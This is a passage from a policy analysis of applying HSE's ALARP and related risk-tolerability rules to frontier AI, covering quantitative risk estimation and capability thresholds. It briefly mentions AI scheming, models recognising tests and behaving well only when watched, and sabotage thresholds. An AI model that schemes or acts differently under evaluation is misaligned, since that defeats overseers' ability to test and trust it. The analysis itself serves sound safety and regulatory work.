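Regulators have given only rough guidance. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, was for inspectors of major chemical sites. It assumed a factor of at least 1 in the tolerable region, rising with the level of risk, and mentioned a suggested upper value of 10. It acknowledged that nobody had worked out how the factor should rise from 1 to 10. Inspectors could also raise the factor where a hospital or many children were nearby. A drafter should start somewhere above 1, because a factor of 1 makes the test an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits, and HSE insists elsewhere that the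 disproportion must always be gross.

HSE's guidance sets firmer rules on what counts as a cost. An operator may include the price of installing, running and maintaining the safeguard, along with production lost as a direct result, but must subtract any savings the safeguard brings. It can't argue that it is unable to afford the safeguard, because inspectors ignore the size and finances of the company. If several options pass the test, the operator must choose the one that leaves the least risk, even if another is much cheaper and almost as safe.

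### Following good practice instead

Most operators never do this calculation, because for everyday dangers HSE mostly compares what they do with recognised good practice. A factory that fits the standard guard to a machine doesn't need to estimate how often the machine would otherwise injure someone. HSE assumes that whoever wrote the standard already weighed the risk against the cost.

Good practice must come from a source that HSE regards as authoritative, such as legislation, an official code or government guidance. HSE will also consider documents from standards bodies and professional or trade associations if safety specialists generally accept them. The required controls apply regardless of the risk estimate. If good practice calls for a guard on a machine, the guard must be in place even if the machine runs so briefly that the estimated risk is small.

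Following good practice spares the operator a laborious calculation, but the legal duty to reduce the risk remains. HSE warns that a practice may be universal in an industry and still not be good enough. Good practice can also go out of date as technology improves, and it may cover only some of the risks at a complicated site. Where no relevant good practice exists, the operator has to assess the risk explicitly.

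### When the likelihood is unknown

The valve calculation started from a known chance of an explosion. HSE has a separate procedure for the many new hazards for which nobody has such a figure. HSE takes a precautionary approach when the information is too poor for an ordinary risk assessment but there is good reason, from evidence or a plausible causal explanation, to believe that serious harm might occur, even if the chance is remote.

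How assessors handle uncertainty depends on which information is missing. If the consequences are fairly clear but their likelihood isn't, assessors give more weight to the consequences, and in the extreme case they assume the event will happen. If the consequences are unclear, they assign plausible ones to the hazard and work through scenarios. For example, regulators may assume that a suspected carcinogen does cause cancer and control it very strictly. Control measures become stricter as uncertainty grows, particularly if the harm would be irreversible or affect future generations.

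Under a purely numerical rule, a company with no estimate can say that nobody has shown it to be over the limit. HSE's approach removes that advantage by tightening controls when information is poor. HSE also does not treat a lack of evidence of risk as evidence that there is none, although it gives some weight to a long and thorough search that finds nothing. The weak point is the choice of scenarios, since overly mild ones will miss the danger and far-fetched ones could justify almost any restriction.

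Some decisions can be made without estimating a probability. HSE says its nuclear inspectors would not have licensed the type of reactor used at Chernobyl, because under certain conditions the reaction could speed up when the cooling water turned to steam. Similarly, HSE looks first for a way to avoid a hazard altogether, and turns to controlling the risk only if there is no viable alternative.

Public concern can also outweigh a low estimate of risk. In 1993 four young people died canoeing in Lyme Bay, off the south coast of England. The historic risk of death from such activities was low, and Britain normally reserved licensing for things like explosives factories and nuclear plants. But a public consultation supported new controls, and from April 1996 regulations required commercial providers of certain caving, climbing and water sports to hold a licence. HSE suggests that society expects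 a very high standard of care from organisations that take young people into challenging situations.

This expectation is reasonable, and a count of past deaths would not reflect it. Still, the case does not clearly show regulators how to tell a lasting expectation from a passing scare, and HSE warns that regulating in response to passing shifts in opinion carries heavy penalties. After a shocking accident, an AI developer may face a licensing scheme even if the estimated risk is low.

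### "At least as good" and best available technology

French railway engineers use a simpler rule called GAMAB, short for *globalement au moins aussi bon*, or "overall at least as good". A new transport system must be at least as safe overall as a comparable existing one. "Overall" means a designer can accept more of one danger in return for less of another. Nobody has to put a value on a life or decide how much risk society should bear, because the existing system serves as the standard.

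GAMAB works well for a metro line because older lines have long safety records. The natural comparison for a new AI model is its predecessor, but nobody has reliably measured the chance that the predecessor will contribute to a catastrophe. If the first model was too dangerous, every later model could be equally dangerous and still comply. GAMAB also requires only that a new model be at least as safe as the old one, while ALARP would require a developer to reduce the risk further if a cheap safeguard were available.

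Environmental regulators often require the best available technology, meaning the most effective methods that a factory's industry has developed. In EU law, "available" covers only methods that the industry can use on economically viable terms. HSE considered a stricter version, in which every operator uses state-of-the-art controls whatever the circumstances, and objected that furniture makers would need the sterile conditions of a medicines factory. For AI, the more serious problem may be that the best available safeguards are still too weak. Such a rule can set a minimum standard for safeguards, but meeting it doesn't show that a model is safe enough to release.

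### Objections to the framework

Critics find ALARP vague. In the valve example, two competent inspectors could choose factors of 3 and 10 and reach opposite conclusions. HSE replies that neither regulators nor industry have wanted a fixed multiplier, because both see the drawbacks of regulating by arbitrary numbers. It adds that further improvements usually end up costing far more and achieving far less, so the place to stop is fairly obvious. That is often true of valves and guards, where engineers know what each option does, but the defence is weaker where nobody can say how much a safeguard reduces the risk.

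The published figures cause a different problem, because companies use them as targets. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues (2018), in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, describe errors they have seen as industrial safety consultants. The limits for individual risk cover all the dangers a person faces at a site, yet companies often apply them to one accident scenario at a time. If a worker is exposed to 20 scenarios, each with a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of death, the total is 1 in 500, which is double the limit for workers. Others confuse individual and societal risk. Some, for example, believe that the individual limit should be ten times stricter when ten people are exposed, although each person's risk has not changed.

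Errors can also lead a company to buy expensive protection it doesn't need. HSE's documents do say that the figures are guidelines and that operators must do better than the upper limit where they reasonably can. But people remember a number more easily than the conditions attached to it, so a drafter who includes a number should state in the same sentence what it covers and that meeting it is not enough.

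A third objection is that ALARP gives companies an excuse to save money. The rules on cost largely answer this, because a company has to prove gross disproportion and can't use its own lack of funds as a reason. At the upper limit, cost doesn't count, and HSE says that an operator must meet such basic requirements even if doing so would put it out of business. However, regulators get some of their cost estimates from industry, and HSE acknowledges that these may well be exaggerated. Competition adds to the pressure to save money, and according to Stanley and colleagues, the UK chemical industry has raised the concern that strict criteria could put British companies at a disadvantage in world markets.

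AI developers could make that argument more forcefully, because many safeguards mainly cause delay. HSE counts the cost of shutting a plant down while workers fit new equipment. A developer might likewise count the revenue lost while a release waits for more testing, and perhaps the customers lost to a rival. Those sums are so large that a developer could present almost any delay as grossly disproportionate. An ALARP rule for AI should therefore say whether lost time counts as a cost. There is a good case for leaving out losses to competitors, because much of that loss would disappear if every developer had to take the same precaution.

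The framework is also least developed for disasters that kill many people at once, the kind of harm that most worries people about AI. HSE's only figure for societal risk is the limit derived from Canvey Island. HSE believes that judgements of gross disproportion should take such disasters into account, but notes that the courts have given no guidance on societal concerns. In its withdrawn guidance, HSE said that inspectors would not enforce reductions in purely societal risk, and asked companies to adopt low-cost measures voluntarily. When Stanley and colleagues wrote in 2018, the government had still not decided how to put societal risk into practice.

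### Using ALARP for frontier AI

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* proposes bringing ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") into safety cases for frontier AI. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. British nuclear operators must present one that satisfies inspectors. The proposed method is to remove a hazard if possible, reduce the risk if not, and record any risk that remains. A named "risk owner" then decides whether to accept the remaining risk or do more to reduce it.

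In one of the paper's examples, a model has learned about chemical and biological weapons from its training data. The developer can't remove every relevant text from so much data, so it trains the model to refuse dangerous requests. Because this training is imperfect, the developer then teaches the model to reason about safety rules before it answers.

Keeping such a record would be better than testing a finished model and releasing it if nothing alarming turns up. But a developer could easily do all this and still omit the ALARP judgement. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* cites work by OpenAI and Apollo Research that reduced scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer didn't intend, from over 10% to under 1%. The paper suggests the developer might accept the remainder as residual risk. Under ALARP, a large reduction is not enough to justify stopping. The developer would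 have to list what else could reduce the remaining risk, and show that each further measure would require effort and expense grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

ALARP still fails if the harm of an existential catastrophe is infinite, since the developer would have to adopt every safeguard that reduced the chance at all, including never releasing the model. A finite value makes the calculation possible but not reliable. Suppose a safeguard reduces the chance of human extinction by 1 in a million. With eight billion people alive, it prevents 8,000 expected deaths, worth £8 billion at HSE's 2001 value. With a disproportion factor of 10, the developer should be willing to spend up to £80 billion. If the safeguard reduces the chance by only 1 in a billion, the limit is £80 million. No existing test of an AI system could tell these cases apart, so a developer could escape nearly all of the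 duty by arguing for the smaller reduction. The calculation also counts only the deaths of people now alive, at a value derived from small changes in road safety.

Other parts of the British framework come closer than ALARP to solving the problem. HSE holds that society finds some risks unacceptable because their consequences are too extreme, "however small the likelihood". Human extinction is an obvious candidate, and the cost of safeguards isn't considered for risks in the unacceptable region. Taken literally, this would ban any technology that could conceivably cause extinction. HSE's conditions for precaution could narrow the ban, because they require evidence or a plausible causal explanation before a harm counts. A sound theoretical argument can be enough, tested by peer review if necessary. Researchers disagree about whether the argument that AI could take over meets that standard,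 so the rule would have to specify who decides.

For scenarios that pass the filter, a drafter could borrow HSE's practice of assuming that the event will happen. The developer would have to show that its safeguards would hold if a model attempted a catastrophe, rather than estimate how likely such an attempt is. The drafter could instead set a separate numerical limit on the chance of catastrophe, if anyone can estimate that chance well enough to apply the limit. ALARP would then govern the remaining risk, along with smaller harms for which its calculations make sense.

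*Clear, Compelling Arguments* says that a risk owner might choose to deploy a system when further risk reduction would be grossly disproportionate. In Britain the operator makes that judgement first, but the Health and Safety Executive can reject the safety case and the courts have the final say. The same test is much weaker if an AI developer is the risk owner and nobody can overrule its judgement.

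Most British operators can avoid estimating risk by following good practice, but frontier AI has little of it. Ziosi and colleagues found that existing standards for managing AI risk mostly address narrow systems built for particular tasks. The practices now emerging for frontier AI are not based on a stable scientific consensus, and some may undermine established risk management. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* also lists the lack of standards among the biggest obstacles to safety cases for advanced AI. When good practice is missing, HSE usually falls back on an explicit risk assessment, but that requires estimates that AI developers struggle to produce.

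Good practice from other fields can fill part of the gap. When a hazard has no good practice of its own, HSE looks for good practice in comparable circumstances and adapts it if necessary. Computer security has established ways to protect valuable files, and developers could apply them to the files that make up a model. Other fields have less good practice to offer for a model that might deceive its testers.

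Britain's 2000 regulations on genetically modified microorganisms, as HSE describes them, list 14 well-accepted principles of good practice and require laboratories to apply them in step with advancing scientific knowledge. A law for a field as young as AI could do the same, so that the duty grows as researchers learn what works and legislators don't have to rewrite it each time.

Until then, a regulator could ask developers the two questions that HSE put to chemical companies: "What more can I do to reduce the risks?" and "Why have I not done it?" A developer would have to list the safeguards it had considered, including any that its competitors already used, and explain why it had rejected each one. A competitor's use of a safeguard is decent evidence that it is practicable. But a developer that matched its competitors would not necessarily be safe, since the whole industry may be doing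 too little.

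## Estimating AI risk well enough to compare it with a limit

A regulator that caps the yearly chance of an AI disaster at 1 in 10,000 needs someone to estimate that chance. Analysts can start from past counts when they estimate the risk of road deaths, but AI has caused too few disasters for that. Instead, they split the path from an AI system to a harm into steps, give each step a probability and multiply the probabilities. Experts supply many of these probabilities because nobody has the data to calculate them.

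### Multiplying out one attack

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of cyberattack this way. For each one, the expected yearly loss is

attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

In one of the nine, a gang of about ten people breaks into a small or medium-sized company through a flaw in its public-facing software. It copies the company's files, encrypts its systems and demands a ransom. The modellers first estimated the loss in a world where AI gives attackers no real help. They assumed that ten gangs carry out this exact attack, that each makes 200 attempts a year, and that a success costs the victim about $0.8 million in ransom and recovery. The chance of success depends on nine steps that can fail:

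| Step | Best guess | Range (5th to 95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|
| Break in | 60% | 25–90% |
| Run malicious code | 50% | 20–90% |
| Gain administrator rights | 70% | 25–90% |
| Map the network | 85% | 70–95% |
| Spread to other machines | 65% | 50–80% |
| Gather valuable files | 90% | 75–95% |
| Keep control from outside | 90% | 80–100% |
| Copy the files out | 85% | 70–90% |
| Encrypt the systems | 80% | 60–90% |

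Each probability is conditional on the previous step succeeding, so multiplying the best guesses gives 6.4%. The expected loss is then 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million, or about $102 million a year.

Attackers may also have several routes to the same goal. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) combines independent routes by calculating the chance that all of them fail and subtracting it from 1. If the first route had a 6.4% chance of success and a second had a 5% chance, the chance that at least one worked would be 1 − (0.936 × 0.95), or about 11%.

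The $102 million figure looks more precise than its inputs. The modellers got to ten gangs by guessing that the main ransomware services had about 700 criminal affiliates, then narrowing that number to gangs of the right size that attack smaller companies, both steal and encrypt files, and get in through software flaws. They had estimates of 150, 350 and 400 attempts per year, and settled on 200. The two higher estimates were based on a success rate of about 10%, but the model's own steps give 6.4%.

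To account for AI, experts estimate how each input would change if attackers had a system that could solve a particular benchmark task. The tasks come from two benchmarks, one made up of 40 puzzles from hacking contests and the other of 40 real software flaws. When a new AI model comes out, an analyst can look up how far it gets on the benchmarks and read off the risk without convening the experts again. Some inputs are poorly matched to their benchmark, though. The modellers tied the size of ransom payments to the hacking puzzles while noting that the two probably have little to do with each other.

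### Carrying the uncertainty through

Multiplying the nine low ends in the table gives a 0.1% chance of success, and multiplying the nine high ends gives 43%. Neither result is likely, because the estimates would have to be wrong in the same direction at every step. Analysts therefore use a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a value for each input from its range, multiplies the values, and repeats this many thousands of times. Murray and colleagues draw all the inputs in a run from the same expert, which accounts for experts who overrate attackers at every step.

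A simulation also corrects an error in the simple multiplication of best guesses. A best guess is the most likely value, which can be well below the average. For example, under the modellers' formula for quantities, an input with a minimum of 1, a most likely value of 10 and a maximum of 40 has an average of (1 + 4 × 10 + 40) / 6, or 13.5.

For attackers with the best AI of late 2025, the simulated expected yearly loss from this one kind of attack ranged from $8.8 million to $1.75 billion, a factor of about 200. If a regulator had set a limit of $500 million, the risk would be above or below it depending on whether the rule used the median, the average or the upper end of the range.

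The figure also isn't yet what most rules would need. It assumes that attackers have unrestricted use of the AI system and that defenders don't respond, so it describes the risk before safeguards. Comparing it with a limit on residual risk would require at least one more input, the chance that an attacker gets past the developer's safeguards. The figure covers only one narrow kind of attack, and even all nine kinds together leave out much of cybercrime.

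### Who supplies the probabilities

The modellers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For every input and benchmark task, each expert gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lay in between. They then discussed their reasons in an online workshop and estimated again. One scenario required 50 such judgements from each expert, so they covered only the scenario of a ransomware attack on smaller companies.

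For the other scenarios and the range of losses above, the modellers used simulated experts, asking a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to make estimates under five different professional profiles. On the ransomware model, its probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Multiplying the estimates together compounds these differences, and in some cases the human panel's estimate of the increase in total risk was more than ten times the simulated one. The simulated experts also disagreed with one another less than the humans did, perhaps because the five profiles were too alike.

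The estimated loss rose in seven of the nine scenarios but fell for ransomware against large companies and espionage by states. The simulated experts predicted that the AI tools of the time would sometimes hinder skilled attackers. But they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which cut off the largest losses and lowered the average. Part of the apparent fall in risk therefore came from how they expressed their uncertainty.

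Jackson and colleagues report strong interest in simulated experts, because few people know both AI and a field such as virology, and their time is expensive. They mention promising work in which simulated estimates correlate highly with human ones. Correlation isn't enough for comparing risk with a limit, because estimates that are always ten times too low still correlate perfectly with the true values. Checking estimates against real outcomes is still an unsolved problem, and groups of human experts also disagree with each other.

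### Estimates of biological risk

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that a panel on cyberattacks can draw on decades of breach reports, while sophisticated modern biological attacks have hardly ever been attempted. Estimates for biological attacks therefore depend even more on judgement. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records ("superforecasters") how likely humans were to cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028.

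The median expert estimated 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most participants didn't expect AI to do so until after 2030, but according to the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, OpenAI's o3 model had already done it by April 2025. The experts' own reasoning therefore implies that the 1.5% estimate applied almost as soon as they gave it.

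GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates the risk of epidemics caused by a lone attacker, using a model with six inputs drawn from past cases, forecasts and interviews. If AI helps with planning attacks and enables an additional 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, the estimated yearly chance of such an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, which adds 12,000 expected deaths a year. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the work and arrived at similar medians. Dividing the added deaths by the increase in probability gives about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, so the result depends as much on the assumed size of the epidemic as on its likelihood.

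A median doesn't show how much forecasters disagree. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, a later survey of 77 forecasters by Parry, Williams and colleagues, again found a median of 0.3% for a comparable outbreak in 2028. But a quarter of the forecasters said 0.005% or less, and a quarter said 1% or more. The survey also tested their accuracy by having them predict the result of a laboratory trial with novices. The median forecast was that 27% of novices with AI help would complete the core tasks, but 5% did. The virologists were furthest off, predicting 40%.

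The first group of forecasters expected AI to take years longer to pass a virology test than it did, and the second expected AI to be more useful in laboratory work than it was. Because these errors ran in opposite directions, no simple correction, such as doubling every estimate, would have fixed both.

Even estimates this poor can sometimes show whether a risk exceeds a limit. The British limit for major industrial sites, extended along a line with a slope of 1, would allow an accident killing 100,000 people once in ten million years. Taken at face value, the median expert forecasts imply that AI could add 1.2 percentage points to the annual risk of an event that deadly, which is 120,000 times the limit. Even if the experts overestimated AI's effect by a factor of 10,000, the added risk would still exceed the limit. A regulator might well choose a looser limit, since the British one was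 meant for a single site. But the closer an estimate is to the limit, the more precise it has to be. The ransomware estimate had a narrower spread than some of these forecasts, yet it could not show whether a limit of $500 million was exceeded.

### How much testing would prove

Instead of asking experts, a developer could try to demonstrate a low rate of failure by testing. Suppose a system fails with probability p in each independent trial. The chance of n trials without a failure is

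(1 − p)^n

If a system's failure rate is 3/n, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is about 5%. So after n clean trials, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. At that confidence, 300 clean trials show a rate below about 1%, and three million show a rate below about one in a million.

A manufacturer would need three billion flight-hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight, to demonstrate by testing alone that it meets aviation's limit of one failure in a billion flight-hours. The historical record is also too short to confirm that a risk is low. After fifty years without a large biological attack, we could conclude only that the yearly chance was below about 6%, which is 20 times the median forecast.

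Aircraft engineers avoid this problem by testing parts separately. If a crash requires two independent systems to fail in the same hour, each can fail as often as once in 32,000 hours and the pair will still meet the limit. Engineers can demonstrate that rate with about 95,000 hours of testing. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains why this method doesn't carry over to AI. Engineers can model a power grid as generators, lines and breakers with known failure rates, but they can't easily divide a neural network into parts that fail separately. Two safeguards built on similar models may also miss the same attack, and multiplying their failure rates would then badly underestimate how often both fail.

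AI developers do have one advantage over aircraft makers, since they can run copies of a system in parallel. A million copies would get through three billion hours in about four months. Time is therefore less of an obstacle than the assumption behind the 3/n rule, that the tests resemble future use and the failure rate stays the same. That assumption can break in several ways:

- **Attackers search for failures.** A prompt that defeats a safeguard might turn up once in ten million random tests. Once somebody finds and shares it, attackers can use it every time, and the tested rate no longer describes anything.
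- **Use shifts.** Customers connect a model to new tools, retrain it or give it jobs that nobody tested. Wisakanto and colleagues compare the assessor's task to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while running.
- **The system may recognise a test.** If a model behaves well because it has worked out that someone is testing it, more tests of the same kind add no evidence about how it behaves elsewhere.

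A test run without failures rules out frequent failures under the tested conditions, but by itself it can't support a claimed failure rate of one in a billion for a system that people are trying to break.

### What people mean by "unquantifiable"

People who say that AI risk can't be quantified may mean that the harm is too rare to measure, that there is no agreed unit for measuring it, or that nobody has thought of it yet. These are separate problems, and work on one does little to solve the others.

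An AI-assisted epidemic is a rare harm that can be measured in deaths, but its probability is hard to estimate. More incident reports, better experiments and more careful forecasting can all narrow the range of estimates.

Discrimination is often easier to measure than to compare with other harms. If a company uses AI to screen thousands of job applicants, an auditor may be able to measure quite precisely how often it rejects equally qualified people from different groups. But nobody can measure how many such rejections are as bad as one death, and a larger sample won't help. For loss of public trust, people may not even agree on what to measure. Murray and colleagues avoid the issue by expressing all the harm from cyberattacks in dollars, though they note that attacks can also cause psychological harm and even deaths. They don't claim that their methodology paper covers diffuse harms such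 as disruption of the labour market.

A drafter can give each of these harms its own limit in its own unit, such as a maximum gap in rejection rates between groups. That avoids converting discrimination into deaths or dollars. But somebody still has to choose each limit, and the limits can't be added into a total risk.

The estimate leaves out any scenario that nobody has listed. Engineers can add a "leak" term to account for routes to harm that they haven't modelled. The methodology paper sets this term to zero for simplicity, though it acknowledges that it probably hasn't covered every route. It also chooses scenarios in a way that favours attacks that have been common in the past. The modellers argue that wholly new kinds of attack are probably a small part of the risk over the next 12 months. That assumption may be fair for ransomware, but it is much weaker for a new and more capable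 system, where unfamiliar dangers are the main worry.

Wisakanto and colleagues try to reduce the number of missing scenarios by having assessors systematically go through what a system can do, what it knows and what it has access to, and ask how each could lead to harm. Wisakanto and colleagues also recommend leaving an ample buffer for dangers that nobody foresaw. For example, a regulator could require the total estimated risk from the listed scenarios to stay within half of the limit. The buffer is sensible, but its size is a guess because no one has data on unforeseen scenarios.

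### Which problems a tolerability criterion shares

Replacing the limit with a tolerability criterion doesn't remove these problems, though it eases some of them.

An operator applying ALARP to a rare harm needs a probability only to calculate whether a safeguard is worth its cost, not to follow good practice or to plan as if the event will happen. Even for the calculation, a rough estimate is sometimes enough. Suppose a safeguard costs £1 million. With HSE's 2001 value of £1 million for preventing a death and a disproportion factor of 10, the operator must adopt it if it prevents at least 0.1 expected deaths. For an epidemic that would kill 100,000 people, that means lowering the probability by at least one in a million over the safeguard's lifetime. Experts who disagree widely about the total risk might still agree that a cheap safeguard would reduce it by at least that much.

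Harms without a unit are just as hard to handle under a tolerability criterion, because regulators still have to weigh them against benefits and costs. But regulators can do this in words, for example by explaining why a hiring system's errors are unacceptable without saying how many deaths they equal. The explanation may be easier to challenge than a made-up conversion rate, though it is open to the usual complaint that ALARP is vague.

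Unlisted scenarios are a problem for both tolerability criteria and numerical limits. An operator can't weigh a safeguard against a danger nobody has thought of. Broad safeguards, such as releasing a model in stages or keeping the ability to shut it down, may work against unforeseen dangers, but a cost-benefit calculation leaves out this benefit. A tolerability criterion does at least require the operator to reassess the risk as knowledge improves. A numerical limit needs a separate rule for that, or an operator could meet the limit once and never revisit the estimate.

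### Whether rough numbers help

The best argument for rough numbers is that people can see what to disagree with. Someone who thinks the ransomware gangs make 400 attempts a year instead of 200 can double the estimated loss and explain why. It is harder to correct a report that says only that AI "significantly" increases the risk. Numbers can also be checked against real losses. The methodology paper argues that if a model predicts ten times the damage and real losses don't change, the people who built it have to review their estimates.

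Forecasts can also help rank safeguards. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its experts to suppose that AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus. Their median forecast for a large epidemic rose from 0.3% to 1.25% a year. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against attempts to bypass safeguards and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. Together, the two measures removed about nine-tenths of the increase. They would still look worthwhile if all these figures were several times too high. A ranking is less reliable when the errors differ between options, as they might if the experts understand DNA screening better than AI safeguards.

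The case against is that people forget the caveats, as they do with HSE's figures. A minister who hears "$102 million a year" may never learn that the number of gangs could be anywhere from 1 to 40. Murray and colleagues themselves advise against using their exact figures for decisions, and Koessler and colleagues call AI risk estimates "still highly unreliable". Agreement among experts can add to the false confidence. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, forecasts converged after participants saw the trial's results and one another's predictions. The trial's results were evidence, but people also move towards a group's view when it is wrong. A developer that wants to pass can also exploit the wide choice of methods by picking whichever panel gives the lower figure.

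Wisakanto and colleagues offer a partial remedy. Their assessors place likelihood and severity in broad bands, which may span a factor of ten, and write down the evidence and assumptions behind each choice. A band shows the assessor's uncertainty better than a figure like "$102 million" does. If the limit falls inside the band, the assessor can't tell whether the risk exceeds it, and a more precise figure would only hide that uncertainty.

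On balance, the objections count against using rough estimates to decide close cases, but only weakly against using them to compare safeguards, find the weakest assumption or spot a risk thousands of times over a limit. A rule that relies on estimates should require the developer to publish the full range, the inputs, the scenarios it left out and who supplied the judgements. Koessler and colleagues similarly want risk estimates to inform decisions about releasing a model, but not to determine them alone until the methods improve.

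## Using capability thresholds in place of risk estimates

Estimates of AI risk are too rough to decide close cases, so most developers use capability thresholds, which don't require a risk estimate at the time of the decision. A developer describes a dangerous ability, such as guiding a novice through making a known biological weapon, and plans safeguards for when a model has it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published policies of this kind by 2024, according to Koessler and colleagues. Testers can check for an ability before release, but they can't check in the same way whether the yearly chance of an epidemic is 1 in 10,000.

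A capability threshold still depends on a view about risk, because someone has to decide which abilities are dangerous enough to include. If the reasoning behind that decision is poor, the threshold will be too, however carefully models are tested against it.

### Deriving a threshold from a risk limit

Koessler and colleagues proposed that developers explicitly work out how an AI system's capabilities relate to risk. A developer first sets a risk limit. It then builds a risk model of the paths from the system's capabilities to the harm, and uses it to find the capability level at which the risk would exceed the limit. Finally, it chooses safeguards that would keep the risk under the limit once a system reaches that level.

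Here is how that might work, with invented figures. A developer decides that its model may add no more than 1 in 1,000 to the yearly chance of a deliberate epidemic. It believes that ten novices a year would try to cause one with the model's help, and that none of them could do the laboratory work unaided. Someone who could do the laboratory work would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of managing everything else, from obtaining materials to avoiding the police. If the model enables a share q of novices to do the laboratory work, the added risk is about

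10 × q × 1/1,000

The risk reaches the limit when q is 10%. The developer can therefore set its threshold at one novice in ten completing the laboratory work with the model's help, and run a trial to test whether the model reaches it. A safeguard that stopped nine in ten attempts would keep the risk within the limit even if every novice could complete the work with the model's help.

The developer still had to estimate the risk, but it did so earlier. If 100 novices a year would try instead of ten, the threshold should be 1%, and no test of the model can show how many will try. Still, people can argue about the number of attackers more honestly when no finished model is waiting for release. US nuclear regulation provides a precedent, since officials use the safety goals to help decide which general requirements power plants need.

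Ideally, the risk model would include every path to harm. Koessler and colleagues accept that this is extremely difficult for a general-purpose technology, so they would start with a few key scenarios. Developers could improve the model with data on near misses and small-scale harm, and could vary each assumption to see which ones change the result most.

Koessler and colleagues nevertheless advise companies to rely mainly on the capability thresholds, because test results are much less uncertain than risk estimates. They say risk limits should inform, but not determine, where a company sets its thresholds. A company might keep a threshold that its own estimates suggest is too lax, because the capability has large benefits or because it has good reason to distrust the estimates. This flexibility is sensible when estimates are bad, but it also makes it easy for a company to avoid tightening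 a threshold, since there will nearly always be some reason to distrust an estimate of AI risk. A drafter could require the company to publish the estimate along with its reasons for overriding it.

They also suggest using a risk limit directly, as a backstop in case capability thresholds are badly placed or out of date. If the estimated risk passed the limit, the company would have to notify its board or a regulator, or run further tests, even if the model had crossed no capability threshold.

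Koessler and colleagues found that in 2024 companies seemed to ask mostly whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, and rarely how likely that harm was. They warn that leaving out likelihood can make thresholds too strict, because attackers may have no access to the model or society may have improved its defences. It can also hide differences between threats, since a capability that ten people would misuse and one that ten thousand would misuse could both cause a catastrophe.

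### How OpenAI and Anthropic word their thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is in its second version, dated April 2025. OpenAI still applied it in September 2026, when the company's *Path to Astra* announced the first model to reach one of the framework's highest thresholds. Anthropic has revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) more often, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026.

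Each threshold below takes one or more of three forms: a number, a description of what the model can do, or a word such as "significantly" that leaves the cut-off to judgement.

| Developer and area | What meets the threshold | Form |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biological and chemical, High | Gives novices "meaningful" help to create known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Described ability with a judgement word |
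| OpenAI, biological and chemical, Critical | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole production cycle without human help | Described ability |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity, High | Removes bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets | Described ability with a judgement word |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity, Critical | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a goal alone | Described ability |
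| OpenAI, AI self-improvement, High | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Described ability |
| OpenAI, AI self-improvement, Critical | Works as a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Described ability or a number |
| Anthropic, known kinds of chemical and biological weapon | Can "significantly help" people with basic technical training make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Judgement word |
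| Anthropic, new kinds of chemical and biological weapon | Replaces the rare expert whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit | Described ability |
| Anthropic, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Has extensive access, heavy reliance on it and "moderate" capacity for subterfuge, so that serious sabotage is plausible | Description of ability and use, with judgement words |
| Anthropic, automated research | Replaces all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or doubles the pace of AI progress | Numbers |

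Only two of the ten thresholds include a numerical test, and both concern AI research. This is probably because a company can time its own research and count its own engineers, but can't count the weapons people would have built with a model's help. The numbers measure cost and speed, not harm.

Even these numbers need explanation. Anthropic defines doubled progress as making two years' worth of progress in one year, which isn't the same as doubling researchers' productivity. It compares this rate with both the rate it would have expected and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. Anthropic can count a doubling that it expects as well as one it has observed. It must also be "plausible" that automated research caused a substantial part of the doubling, so the numerical test still requires judgement.

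Words that require judgement, such as "significantly", matter more in the thresholds for weapons. Suppose 4% of novices complete a laboratory task unaided and 8% complete it with a model's help. The model doubles the success rate, but 92% of the novices who use it still fail. Two testers could accept these results and still disagree about whether the model helps "significantly".

OpenAI's term "meaningful" has the same weakness, but OpenAI narrows it by describing who counts as a novice and by comparing models with the tools available in 2021. This fixed baseline prevents a model from staying below the threshold merely because last year's model was nearly as helpful.

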